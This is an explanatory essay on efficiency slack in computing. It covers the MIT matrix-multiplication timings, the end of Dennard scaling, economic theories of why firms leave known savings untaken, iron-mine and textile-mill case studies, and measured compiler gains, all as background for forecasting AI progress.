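# Why efficiency slack persists in computing, and what its exhaustion means for AI progress

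## What efficiency slack in computing is

Efficiency slack is the gap between the computing resources a system uses and the resources it would use if its builders applied the best methods already known. Most computer systems have some. A program may use one part of a processor while the rest stands idle, or fetch the same numbers from memory thousands of times when reordering the work would have kept them in the processor's cache. The size and causes of the gap are easiest to see in a single calculation that several programmers have timed at each stage of improvement.

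### One matrix multiplication, eight programs

The calculation comes from a group at MIT. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that transistors cannot get much smaller and that further speed will have to come mainly from better software, algorithms and hardware architecture. Their example was multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices (square tables of numbers). Schardl, a member of the group, had already published the detailed timings in his doctoral thesis, *Performance Engineering of Multicore Software* (2016).

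Each entry of the product combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second: c_ij = Σ_k a_ik · b_kj. That takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The product has 4,096² entries, so the full multiplication takes about 2 × 4,096³ = 2³⁷, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. The group ran it on a rented Amazon server with 18 processor cores and a theoretical peak of 835 billion operations per second. At that peak, it would take about 0.16 seconds. The simplest program, three nested loops in Python, took seven hours.

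| Program | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous program | Gain over Python | Share of machine's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | 1 | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 11 | 0.01% |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 47 | 0.03% |
| C with parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8 | 366 | 0.24% |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 3.80 | 18.4 | 6,727 | 4.3% |
| The same, with vectorization | 1.10 | 3.5 | 23,224 | 15% |
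| The same, with hand-picked vector instructions | 0.41 | 2.7 | 62,806 | 40% |
| Strassen's algorithm | 0.38 | 1.1 | 67,150 | 43% |

The first two gains come from changing the language. Python runs through an interpreter, a program that reads each statement, works out what it means, carries it out and updates its records. Here it repeats that cycle for each of the 69 billion passes of the innermost loop. A C compiler translates the whole program into the processor's own instructions before it runs. Java falls in between because its system starts by interpreting the program, then compiles the parts that run most often.

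Parallel loops spread the work over all 18 cores but made the program only 7.8 times faster, a sign that memory had replaced arithmetic as the bottleneck. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store beside the core, and take far longer to reach anything outside it. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture for MIT students, Leiserson (2018) calculated that computing one row of the product, which contains 4,096 numbers, takes about 16.8 million memory accesses with plain loops. Computing a 64-by-64 block, which contains the same number of values, takes about 528,000. To reduce memory accesses, the divide-and-conquer program splits the matrices into smaller and smaller blocks until they fit in the cache. This produced the largest single gain in the series without changing the arithmetic.

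Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The group first let the compiler insert them, then chose Intel's special versions by hand, which made the program another 2.7 times faster. Only the last program changes the amount of arithmetic. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that two matrices, each cut into four blocks, can be multiplied with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight, plus some extra additions. His method made the program about 10 percent faster on this machine.

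The final program ran to more than 850 lines, some 40 times the length of the Python original, and took over 100 hours of work. The factor of 67,000 also overstates the benefit of tuning, because a sensible programmer would have called a ready-made library, and Schardl notes that Intel's is almost as fast as the group's best code. Hennessy and Patterson (2019) reproduce the example in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* but warn that it exaggerates the usual gap, though they think factors of 100 to 1,000 are within reach for many programs. The figure also depends on the problem and the machine. In an informal test in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an online essay, a standard Python library multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in about 40 milliseconds, over 3,000 times faster than nested loops, which took more than two minutes.

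### Slack and undiscovered gains

Slack can be written as the ratio of the resources a system uses to the resources the best known method would use for the same result. For the Python program, that ratio is about 67,000 in running time. Every step in the table counts toward it, including Strassen's algorithm, because each applied something others had already published.

An undiscovered gain is an improvement that needs a new idea. For example, theorists are still finding ways to multiply very large matrices in fewer steps. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes one such technique as exposing a "previously unknown and hence untapped" source of improvement. The numerical gain was small and of theoretical interest, but applying existing methods more diligently would not have produced it.

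An undiscovered gain becomes slack once someone discovers it. The gain from Strassen's method was undiscovered in 1968, and from 1969 it was slack for anyone who multiplied large matrices without the method. Discovery therefore adds to slack and adoption reduces it, so an industry that invents quickly can still have plenty of slack if its members adopt inventions slowly.

Slack can be smaller or larger than the gap between a machine's actual speed and its theoretical peak. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes processor cores that could in principle complete four or six instructions per clock cycle but averaged slightly more than one on many programs. Where nobody knows how to close such a gap, it is not slack. There can also be slack in a machine running at its peak speed, because a cleverer algorithm might need less arithmetic for the same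 task.

Unlike a few lines of matrix code, large programs accumulate slack because programmers often solve a new problem by adapting software written for a different one. In IEEE Spectrum, Leiserson, Schardl and Thompson imagine a developer who needs to recognize spoken yes-or-no answers and adapts a system that recognizes a wide vocabulary. If each such adaptation is 80 percent as efficient as purpose-built code, twenty layers of them leave 0.8²⁰ of the original efficiency, or about 1.2 percent. Even though no single layer looks especially wasteful, the program runs nearly a hundred times slower than it could.

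The word "known" is somewhat vague, because a method that a dozen specialists understand is known but still unavailable to most firms. Schardl wrote in 2016 that making code fast took "substantial expertise and arcane knowledge", and Ding, Leiserson and colleagues still call the field a "fragmented discipline" in *Software Performance Engineering*, a report on a later research seminar. The definition used here counts such methods as known, so slack includes savings an organization could make only by hiring or training people. The economic explanations of slack depend largely on whether those savings are worth the wages.

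### One-time gains and continuing growth

Removing slack raises the level of performance once. If hardware doubles in speed every D years and a program has slack of a factor S, removing all of it equals D × log₂ S years of hardware progress. Schardl made this calculation for the matrix program. Its slack factor of 67,000 is slightly more than 2¹⁶, so at one doubling every two years, the tuning matched over 32 years of improvement in chips. Tuning the finished code again would gain almost nothing, whereas hardware that kept doubling every two years would deliver the same factor again over the next 32 years.

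Suppose a company's systems have slack of a factor of eight, and chips stop improving. By removing a factor of two every two years, the company can keep up its old pace for six years. If its engineers instead did all the work in the first year, performance would jump and then stay flat for five years, ending at the same level. Either way, from the seventh year onward growth can come only from new ideas. An outsider making a forecast from the company's performance alone cannot tell steady removal of slack from steady invention until the slack runs out.

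Slack also tends to get harder to use as it shrinks, since engineers usually take the easiest savings first. Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains from software, algorithms and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and to meet diminishing returns, whereas chip manufacturing once delivered gains regularly.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years, and the prediction became known as Moore's law. More transistors do not by themselves make a program faster.

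For decades a second regularity, Dennard scaling, made chips faster as transistors shrank. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, showed in the 1970s that shrinking a transistor reduced its power use in step with its area. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it must move), V its voltage and f the frequency at which it switches. If every dimension shrinks by a factor k, C and V also fall by k, while f can rise by k. Each transistor's power and area then both fall by k², so the chip can run at a higher clock speed without giving off more heat per square millimeter. Leiserson compares an Apple II of 1977, which cost $1,395 and ran at 1 megahertz, with a Power Macintosh G5 of 2004, which cost $1,499 and ran at 1,800 megahertz.

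Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s, mainly because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage without transistors leaking current even when switched off. The exact date depends on the measure used. Leiserson puts the break at 2004, when clock speeds leveled off. Schardl says that smaller transistors were also faster and more efficient until about 2006. Hennessy and Patterson, who track power per unit of chip area, find that the scaling slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. By their figures, the performance of a single processor running ordinary programs grew by about 50 percent a year between 1986 and 2002, by 23 percent a year once Dennard scaling ended, and eventually by only about 3 percent a year.

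Moore's law outlasted Dennard scaling but has also slowed. Hennessy and Patterson found that by 2018 the gap between Moore's prediction and actual chips was roughly 15-fold. Intel needed five years, from 2014 to 2019, for a step in miniaturization that had historically taken two (Chen 2025, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a newer version of the MIT lecture).

Manufacturers responded by using their extra transistors for more cores, larger caches and wider vector units. Before 2004, an old program ran faster on a new chip with no change to its code. Since then, much of a new chip's performance has been available only to programs adapted to it, so better hardware can create slack in unchanged software. The server in the matrix example has 18 cores that can each do 16 arithmetic operations per cycle, so code that uses one core and does one operation per cycle can reach at most 1/288 of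 the peak. The steps from parallel loops to hand-picked instructions recovered most of the lost performance.

### Compute and the vocabulary of AI progress

Arguments about AI use different names for the same ideas. Compute means computing power, measured either in chips multiplied by hours or in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications like those counted above. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures speed. The matrix example took about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

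Training builds an AI model by adjusting its numbers, or parameters, over enormous amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both consist largely of matrix multiplications, so the example is a small version of the real workload. A speaker at C++Now (2025), a programming conference, put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That equals about two trillion matrix multiplications of the size in the table, which would take the MIT group's server more than 11,000 years at its theoretical peak speed.

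Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes an early OpenAI estimate that by 2020 a network could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with 44 times less training compute than the original. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A lab that uses four times as much compute as before, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has eight times the effective compute.

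These measures can hide slack. The first seven programs in the table all perform the same 137 billion operations, so the seven-hour program and the 0.41-second program have the same FLOP count, although their chip-hours differ greatly. An AI developer can waste compute by doing more arithmetic than the best known algorithm requires or by leaving expensive chips idle during the computation, and a FLOP count includes only the first kind of waste. Algorithmic progress is also ambiguous. A developer that lags behind its rivals reduces its compute needs by the same amount whether it adopts a published technique or invents it, but only an invention improves the best known method.

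The other component of effective compute is hardware scaling, the growth in available compute from better chips, more chips and more spending. Hardware scaling could slow, and whether AI progress would slow with it depends on how much slack developers have left to remove and how fast they can find new ideas. It also depends on why people leave large savings unused for years after the methods are published, and whether a shortage of compute would change that.

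## Economic explanations of why savings go untaken

Firms left known savings unused long before they had computers. Electric locomotives could cut costs by 67 percent in American copper mines from the mid-1920s, yet fewer than a third of the locomotives in use there in 1940 were electric. Harvey Leibenstein took this example from the economist W. E. G. Salter and used it in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966) to argue that firms usually operate well below what their resources and knowledge allow.

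A mine owner might have kept the old locomotives for several reasons. Nobody may have looked for savings while profits were good enough. Managers and crews may have preferred the way they already worked. Or the owner may have calculated that new locomotives would cost more than they saved. Economists have built a theory on each of these reasons. A further theory is that when an input becomes scarce, people invent new methods that use less of it. The theories differ in what they predict when pressure rises, where pressure means anything that makes waste more harmful to an organization, such as scarce or expensive hardware, stronger competition or a legal limit.

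### Organizational slack

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March developed the idea that nobody looks for savings while results are good. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things, which holds together as long as each group receives enough to stay. Organizational slack is whatever the groups receive beyond that minimum, such as a larger staff than the work needs or a comfortable schedule. It differs from efficiency slack but can cause it. A software team with the money to rent twice as many servers as a well-tuned program would need can skip the tuning.

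*A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) also summarizes Cyert and March's theory of when people search for better methods. Managers have limited information and ability to calculate, so they set targets, deal with one goal at a time and follow rules of thumb rather than look for the best possible solution. They search when a problem turns up, which Cyert and March called problemistic search. On this account, a company whose computing bill runs 15 percent over budget will look for savings of about 15 percent and stop when it finds them, even if known methods would cut the bill by a factor of eight.

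In one of Leibenstein's examples, the president of a corporation reported that sales had come within 1 percent of the forecast but spending had exceeded its forecast by 30 percent, mainly because of manufacturing problems. The firm tried new production methods and hired consulting engineers only after this overrun. Leibenstein remarks that it could have done both earlier.

Cyert and March acknowledged that the evidence did not fit their theory well. If problems set off search, struggling firms should innovate more than successful ones, and the studies available in 1963 did not show that. They therefore gave slack a second role. A successful firm has spare money, and some of it goes to longer-term projects that a group inside the firm wants but that managers would reject in lean times. Search set off by problems, by contrast, produces fixes for the immediate trouble. Pitelis suggests that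 problem-driven search is more common in mature lines of business and slack-funded innovation in growing ones. The evidence for this comes from individual company cases, and Pitelis concedes that concepts such as slack are hard to measure.

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested the link between slack and innovation in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), using data on 264 departments of two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking how much a department's output would suffer if it lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell. Departments with too little slack could not risk experiments that might fail, while those with too much let unpromising ones continue. Because the data are managers' own reports, they cannot prove that slack caused the difference. If the pattern holds in computing, a company that responds to a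 hardware shortage by cancelling experiments could remove efficiency slack but also find fewer new ideas.

### X-efficiency and Stigler's objection

When Leibenstein wrote, economists mostly looked for waste in how an economy divides its resources among industries, and assumed that each firm got as much as possible out of its own inputs. A monopoly, for instance, causes waste by charging more than the competitive price, so customers buy less. The loss is roughly half the price gap times the fall in quantity. Leibenstein supposed that monopolies made half of national output, charged 20 percent too much, and lost 1.5 percent of their sales for each 1 percent of extra price. Their sales then fall by 30 percent, and the loss is half of 20 percent times 30 percent, or 3 percent of monopoly output, which is 1.5 percent of national income. He thought even those assumptions were far too high. Most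 of the published estimates he collected, for monopolies and tariffs, were a tenth of a percent or less.

Waste inside firms looked much larger. The International Labour Organization had sent advisers to factories in India, Burma, Pakistan, Israel and elsewhere. They rearranged workshops, changed work methods and sometimes introduced pay by results, without adding equipment. Labor productivity rose 10 percent among furniture makers in Malaya, 75 percent among refrigerator assemblers in Israel and 100 percent in a Burmese workshop that molded railroad brake shoes. Unit labor costs often fell by more than a quarter. In Egypt, workers at one oil refinery had for years produced nearly twice as much as workers at another less than half a mile away. Then new managers took over the weaker refinery and quickly began to improve it with the same workforce.

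Leibenstein used the term X-efficiency for how well an organization uses the inputs it already has. He gave several reasons why the same inputs can yield different outputs. Employment contracts fix pay and hours but leave effort mostly open. Nobody knows exactly how much a given set of people and machines could produce. Some inputs, especially good management, are hard to buy. Competing firms often copy each other's methods instead of trying to improve on them. Where competition is weak, people accept higher costs in return for less pressure and easier relations with colleagues.

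He also showed how a whole industry could settle at high costs. In his model, each firm sets its unit cost according to what it believes the industry average to be, and it assumes that the average hasn't changed since the previous period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm's cost is 40 plus half of last period's average. If the average starts at 100, firms reach 90, then 85, then 82.5, and eventually 80. They stay there even if known methods would allow 50, because 40 plus half of 80 is 80. If a foreign rival with a cost of 50 then takes half the market, the average falls and the local firms settle at 70. Competition therefore removes slack, but costs stop falling at the new level unless competition increases again or someone finds a new method. In the model, an invention, by contrast, lowers the cost that a firm reaches at every level of competition.

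George Stigler of the University of Chicago rejected the idea of X-inefficiency in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976). Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, reduces the attack to two claims: that X-inefficiency is really ignorance and mistakes, and that firms minimize their costs even when similar firms choose different techniques. Both claims rest on an argument about measurement. A worker who slows down gains leisure. If a stricter manager makes the worker speed up, output rises and leisure falls, and an economist who counts only output will report a gain in efficiency when leisure was traded for output. *What is X efficiency?*, a 2016 online essay, adds that Stigler wanted economists to examine differences in information and conflicts between owners and managers before they talked of waste. In computing, a programmer who writes a slow program usually finishes sooner, so a measure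 that counts only processor time treats the extra processor time as waste and leaves out the programming time saved.

Leibenstein answered that savings go untaken mainly because people have discretion over their effort and fail to maximize anything, rather than because they lack information. His best evidence came from factories in India and Pakistan. When the advisers returned to some of them a year or more later, they found that managers had gone back to the old methods. Other managers had adopted a technique in one part of a plant, seen large gains, and never tried it in the rest. All of these managers knew the methods, but a follower of Stigler can still reply that the methods demanded effort the managers did not want to give, and cost figures alone cannot refute that. The historian of economics Craig Freedman, in *The Existence of Definitional Economics*, concludes that the two men argued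 largely at cross purposes because they never agreed on definitions.

Later research has not settled the dispute. Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, counts about 300 empirical studies since 1967. Most estimate a frontier, meaning the most that any firm could produce from given inputs, and measure how far each firm falls short of it. The average score is about 0.8, so a typical firm could make the same output with 20 percent fewer inputs. Scores tend to rise with competition. Spanish banks rose from 0.53 in 1985 to 0.79 in 1995 as the government deregulated them, and Greek banks rose from 0.62 in 1993 to 0.90 in 2005. These results fit Leibenstein's theory, but Frantz notes that the researchers rarely tested the psychological causes it proposes. In an earlier letter, Frantz (2012) granted that a committed neoclassical economist could explain the studies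 away.

Leibenstein and Stigler both expect costs to fall when competition tightens, but they disagree about what a company gives up. If Leibenstein is right, it can use less hardware and lose little except comfort, whereas Stigler's view implies that it loses something its accounts do not show, such as engineers' time, reliability or features that nobody builds. Managers tend to side with Leibenstein. Mefford (2017), in *X-efficiency*, finds that they regard some inefficiency as inevitable in any firm and consider reducing it a large part of their job. Mefford also doubts that rivals quickly drive wasteful firms out of business, since regulation and the difficulty of raising money protect many of them.

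### Waiting for cheaper hardware

A 20 percent difference is small beside the gaps that programmers find in software. One reason these larger gaps persist is that closing them may save little money. If the server in the matrix example rents for $2 an hour, the seven-hour Python run costs about $14, and 100 hours of tuning at $100 an hour pays for itself only after about 700 runs. The economists Armen Alchian and William Allen wrote that something is wasteful only if avoiding it costs less than the waste itself, in a passage that DBx (2022) reprints in *Quotation of the Day* on the blog Cafe Hayek. By that standard, much efficiency slack is not waste, because the best known method costs more to apply than it saves.

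Falling hardware prices extend the argument, since they shrink the savings from better software every year. Suppose an optimization saves a company $2 million a year in hardware on a constant workload, and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year. If hardware cost halves every two years, the saving shrinks at a continuous rate of ln 2 / 2, or 34.7 percent a year. Its value today is the sum of all the future savings:

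V = ∫ 2e^(−(0.10 + 0.347)t) dt = 2 / (0.10 + 0.347) ≈ $4.5 million.

The present value of a saving is V = S / (r + d − g), where S is the current annual saving, r the discount rate, d the rate at which hardware cost falls and g the rate at which the workload grows. If a project saves $2 million a year, the discount rate is 10% and the workload is constant, the saving is worth $20 million when hardware cost stands still. A project that cost $8 million would then earn a large profit, but the same project would lose money if hardware cost fell by more than 15% a year.

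| Hardware cost | Workload | Value of the saving | $8 million project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years | Constant | $4.5 million | Refuse |
| Halves every 5 years | Constant | $8.4 million | Accept |
| Halves every 2 years | Doubles every 2 years | $20 million | Accept |
| Stands still | Constant | $20 million | Accept |
| Stands still | Ends after 3 years | $5.2 million | Refuse |

The company breaks even on the $8 million when hardware cost halves about every 4.6 years. Optimization can be worthwhile even when hardware prices fall faster, if the workload grows quickly enough to offset the decline. This is one reason for large, expanding companies to tune code that smaller ones leave alone. Optimization is less worthwhile for short-lived software. Even if hardware prices stayed constant, the project would pay for itself only if the code stayed in use for just over five years.

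By the same arithmetic, a company should accept projects that cost up to 2.2 years of savings at today's prices if hardware cost halves every two years, and up to ten years of savings if it stays constant. If prices stopped falling, a backlog of refused projects would therefore become profitable all at once. The gain from completing them would not recur unless prices rose or the workload grew. Because the calculation depends on expected prices, managers who learn that chips will stop getting cheaper should start on the backlog immediately, before any budget overruns, whereas Cyert and March would expect them to wait until they miss a target.

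A chip shortage can make an efficiency saving worth even more. When a company cannot buy more chips at any price, each chip it frees is worth the value of the extra work it can do. If freed capacity that once saved $2 million a year now earns $5 million a year, and continues to do so, the saving is worth $50 million at the same discount rate.

Rational delay explains unused savings in computing better than it explains those in Leibenstein's factories, because the saving from rearranging a workshop does not shrink by half every two years. Leibenstein cites a British study of 600 consulting jobs in which clients earned an average return of about 200 percent on the fees and productivity rose by an average of 53 percent. No plausible discount rate would justify refusing a return that high. However, the study covered only jobs whose results the researcher could measure, and firms that hire consultants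 may have more to gain than other firms.

### Scarcity and the direction of invention

Organizational slack, X-efficiency and rational delay all concern known methods, though slack can also fund innovation. Induced innovation is a theory about how new methods are found. John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If chips became expensive compared with engineers, for example, researchers would look for algorithms that need fewer chips.

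Salter objected in 1960 that a higher price for one input does not by itself explain why an inventor should concentrate on that input, because a firm wants to cut its total costs and a dollar saved on wages is worth as much as a dollar saved on machines. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) answered with a formal theory that compares the profits from two kinds of invention. A higher price makes each unit saved worth more, but people use less of a scarce input, so an invention that saves it has a smaller market.

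Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In a simplified version with two inputs, compute (C) and labor (L), a 1 percent improvement in the efficiency of either input raises output in proportion to its share of total costs. Holding technology fixed, the ratio of the compute share to the labor share is proportional to

(C / L)^((σ − 1) / σ),

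where σ is the elasticity. Suppose that the supply of compute halves and labor stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio doubles, so saving compute becomes twice as rewarding relative to saving labor. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½ and the ratio falls by about 30 percent. At exactly 1, nothing changes. With a low elasticity, users cannot do without compute, and they spend more on it in total even as they get less. With a high elasticity, they switch to labor and lose interest in better ways of using compute. Economists disagree about the value of σ in AI research, where the same question decides whether researchers can make up for missing chips.

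The theory is about the direction of invention and does not guarantee more of it. Researchers who turn to saving compute stop working on something else, and if they were already working on the most promising ideas, the overall pace of invention may fall. Invention also takes time, so a brief shortage gives researchers little reason to start work that will bring benefits only after supplies recover.

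### Iron ore mines after foreign competition arrived

For almost a century, the steel mills around the Great Lakes bought their iron ore from nearby mines, mostly in Minnesota. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, studied what happened when these mines lost the protection of distance. A Brazilian producer would send ore to Chicago instead of Europe only if the Chicago price exceeded the European price plus the extra cost of shipping. In the 1994 Canadian government figures Schmitz cites, ore sold in Europe for $38.03 a ton, and shipping a ton cost $6.50 to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago. The Chicago price therefore had to exceed $55.88, 47 percent above the European price, before Brazilian producers would ship there.

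Steel production in Europe and North America collapsed between 1979 and 1982, and ore prices fell with it. Brazilian ore pellets delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20 percent more than local ones in the late 1970s, but over 20 percent less by the early 1980s. Because the mines had not caused this change, Schmitz could treat it as an experiment, much like the sudden abolition of a tariff. Output of Minnesota pellets had fallen by about half in two years, and a quarter of the state's mines were idle.

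| Year | Minnesota output per hour, change since 1980 | Canadian total factor productivity (1981 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | +10% | 1.00 |
| 1982 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 1983 | +14% | 0.86 |
| 1984 | +55% | 0.91 |
| 1986 | +78% | 1.33 |
| 1987 | +122% | 1.34 |
| 1990 | +101% | 1.36 |
| 1995 | +120% | 1.51 |

In Canada, total factor productivity (output per unit of labor, materials and equipment combined) fell in the first years of the crisis, as output shrank, and then rose by about half. Minnesota's miners more than doubled their output per hour between 1980 and 1987, but it was no higher in 1995. Computer hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have matched that gain in about two years.

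Schmitz checked the usual explanations for the productivity gain in Minnesota's mines. Closing weak mines never accounted for more than 7 percent of the gain. Most surviving mines did not shrink, the workforce did not become much more skilled, and the mines spent very little on new equipment. He also found that American steelmakers adopted far more new technology than the mines in the 1980s but raised output per hour by only 63 percent, against 103 percent in iron ore.

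Relative prices did not drive the change either, which counts against a simple reading of Hicks. In Canada, the price of labor rose by about a third relative to new equipment between 1972 and 1980, but equipment per hour worked barely changed. In the 1980s, labor's relative price rose much more slowly, yet equipment per hour increased sharply.

Most of the gain came from changes in work rules. Operators had not been allowed to make simple repairs to their own machines, and repair workers were split into nearly 30 job classifications, each with its own tasks. When a machine stopped, the operator waited for a repair worker, who might then wait for another with a different classification, while furnaces and trucks kept burning fuel. During the crisis, unions and managers relaxed the rules. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five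 operators who took on basic maintenance. Repair work there fell from over half of all hours to about 28 percent.

Two comparisons support Schmitz's account. Mines in Australia and Brazil faced little of the new competition, and their labor productivity changed little during the decade. The exception was Robe River in Australia, where a change of management raised productivity, as falling prices had in Minnesota. There was no crisis, but new owners replaced senior managers and abolished the old work rules in July 1986. Within five years, output rose by about 75 percent and labor productivity tripled.

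Competition among the local mines had never had this effect. When Inland Steel opened a mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, it signed essentially the same union contract as the existing mines. Everyone involved had shared in the protected profits. Towns taxed the ore at around 10 percent of its value and the union won generous pay, but both had to accept less during the crisis. These payments resemble organizational slack as Cyert and March described it.

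The idle machines are harder to explain this way. Workers who wanted more leisure could have had it without stopping the equipment, and stopping it wasted capital and fuel without benefiting anyone. Schmitz suspects that the groups could not agree on how to divide the gains or trust each other to keep a bargain. This explanation is closer to the conflict inside the firm that Cyert and March emphasized than to the preference for an easy life in Leibenstein's account. The case also counts against rational delay, because the savings required little investment and did not shrink with time.

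Mines that still had slack could make these gains more than once. The National mine survived the 1980s but faced closure again in 1993. New owners took it over on condition that the work rules change further, and productivity jumped again within a year.

### Textile mills that received free advice

The iron ore case shows the effect of competitive pressure but leaves open whether managers already knew the better methods. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave Indian textile firms knowledge of better methods without changing the competition they faced. The study covered 17 firms from 2008 to 2011, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action.

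The researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with a control group. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in both groups, then four more months helping managers in the treatment plants adopt practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Because the plants were chosen at random, differences in the owners' talent or ambition could not explain the results, whereas they might in Leibenstein's examples.

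Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues (2010) put the gain at about 10 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. Within three years the treated firms also opened more plants, which suggests the owners thought the improvements were real.

In a 2011 version of the study, Bloom and colleagues report that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Many owners did not know the practices existed, and others did not believe they would make much difference. This favors Stigler's explanation, ignorance, over Leibenstein's, weak motivation. Leibenstein was right, however, that weak competition lets badly run firms survive. Owners had too little time to manage more plants, so the better firms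 could not grow enough to drive out the worse ones.

Pressure alone might have done little for a mill whose owner had never heard of the better practices, because people who miss a target search only where they think a solution might lie. Tuning software also takes specialists, so a hardware shortage should bring savings sooner at companies that already employ them than at companies that must first find them. The experiment covered few firms in one industry, and because the consulting was free, it does not show how many owners would have paid for it.

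### Predictions when pressure rises

The explanations can all be true at once, in different organizations or in different parts of the same one. They imply different records of savings over time:

| Explanation | How fast savings come | How large they are | Whether they repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational slack | Soon after results miss a target | About as large as the shortfall | Yes, if slack builds up again in good years |
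| X-efficiency | Within a few years of stronger competition | Large where competition had been weak | Only if pressure rises again; they may reverse if it eases |
| Rational delay | As soon as expected hardware prices change, plus the time to do the work | Every refused project that the new prices make profitable | Only if the price outlook worsens or workloads grow |
| Induced innovation | Slowly and unpredictably | Uncertain; incentives strengthen if other inputs cannot easily replace the scarce one | Yes, as long as people keep finding new ideas |

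## Compiler improvements since 1998

Programmers can still run a ten-year-old compiler and time the code it produces, so compilers have left a longer record of efficiency gains than most software. An optimizing compiler replaces parts of a program with faster equivalents. It converts the source code into an intermediate form, then applies a series of optimization passes. One pass moves a calculation out of a loop if its result never changes. Another, called inlining, copies a short function into the code that calls it to avoid the overhead of the call. Peephole passes rewrite a few related instructions at a time. For example, the Go compiler replaces x XOR (x XOR y) with y (Lopes and Regehr, 2018, *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*).

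The programmer chooses an optimization level, usually between -O0, which applies almost no optimization, and -O3, the highest standard setting. -Os and -Oz are meant to produce small programs. The two most widely used C compilers, GCC and Clang, are free. Clang uses LLVM, a collection of optimization passes that languages such as Rust and Julia also use. A company can usually adopt years of compiler research by installing a new version and rebuilding its programs, which is much easier than renegotiating a mine's work rules.

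### Proebsting's law and its tests

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. The blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005) reprints his reasoning. He proposed running programs compiled with and without optimization and crediting the whole difference in speed to compiler research. He assumed that the optimized programs ran 4 times as fast after 36 years of research. Those two doublings in 36 years amount to about 4 percent a year. Hardware was then improving by about 60 percent a year, a rate that multiplies speed about 4,700 times in 18 years.

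The estimate was partly a joke about Moore's law, and Proebsting chose the numbers to produce a doubling time of 18 years. In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran the test on a workstation with a 600-megahertz Alpha processor, using the SPEC CPU 95 benchmarks, a standard set of real programs. Scott measured the unoptimized speeds at -O0 and took the optimized speeds from the best scores that the manufacturer, Compaq, had published for a nearly identical machine. Optimization made eight ordinary programs, such as a compiler and a file-compression tool, 3.3 times faster on average. It made nine scientific programs 8.1 times faster on average, or 5.6 times without the two that sped up about 17 times. Counting from 1955, Scott converted the 3.3 and 8.1 averages into gains of 2.8 and 4.9 percent a year and judged the law "probably true".

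The test has biases in both directions. Compaq's C compiler did some optimization even at -O0, which makes the gain from optimization look smaller. Compaq's published scores could use settings tuned for each program, which few users bother with, and this could make the gain look larger. For the scientific programs, Scott also compared unoptimized code from the GNU Fortran compiler with Compaq's published scores, so the ratio includes any difference between the two compilers.

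Lopes and Regehr object to the method because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. A proper test would time programs compiled with successive versions of one compiler on the same machine. This is easy over a few years but hard over decades, because every version has to support the same hardware and programs. They think 4 percent a year "likely overstates" the gains, but they offer no measurement of their own.

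Arseny Kapoulkine, a game-engine programmer, made such a comparison in the blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022). He compiled his library for processing 3D meshes with LLVM 2.7, from April 2010, and LLVM 11, from August 2020. Across twelve algorithms at -O2, code from the newer compiler took between 26 percent less time and 5 percent more, and most of the code ran 10 to 20 percent faster. Compiling took 2.2 times as long. A 15 percent gain over ten years implies that performance doubles about every 50 years, and Kapoulkine proposed rewriting the law to say so. He spent only an evening on the comparison and tested one library, which he had already tuned by hand, so the compiler had little left to improve.

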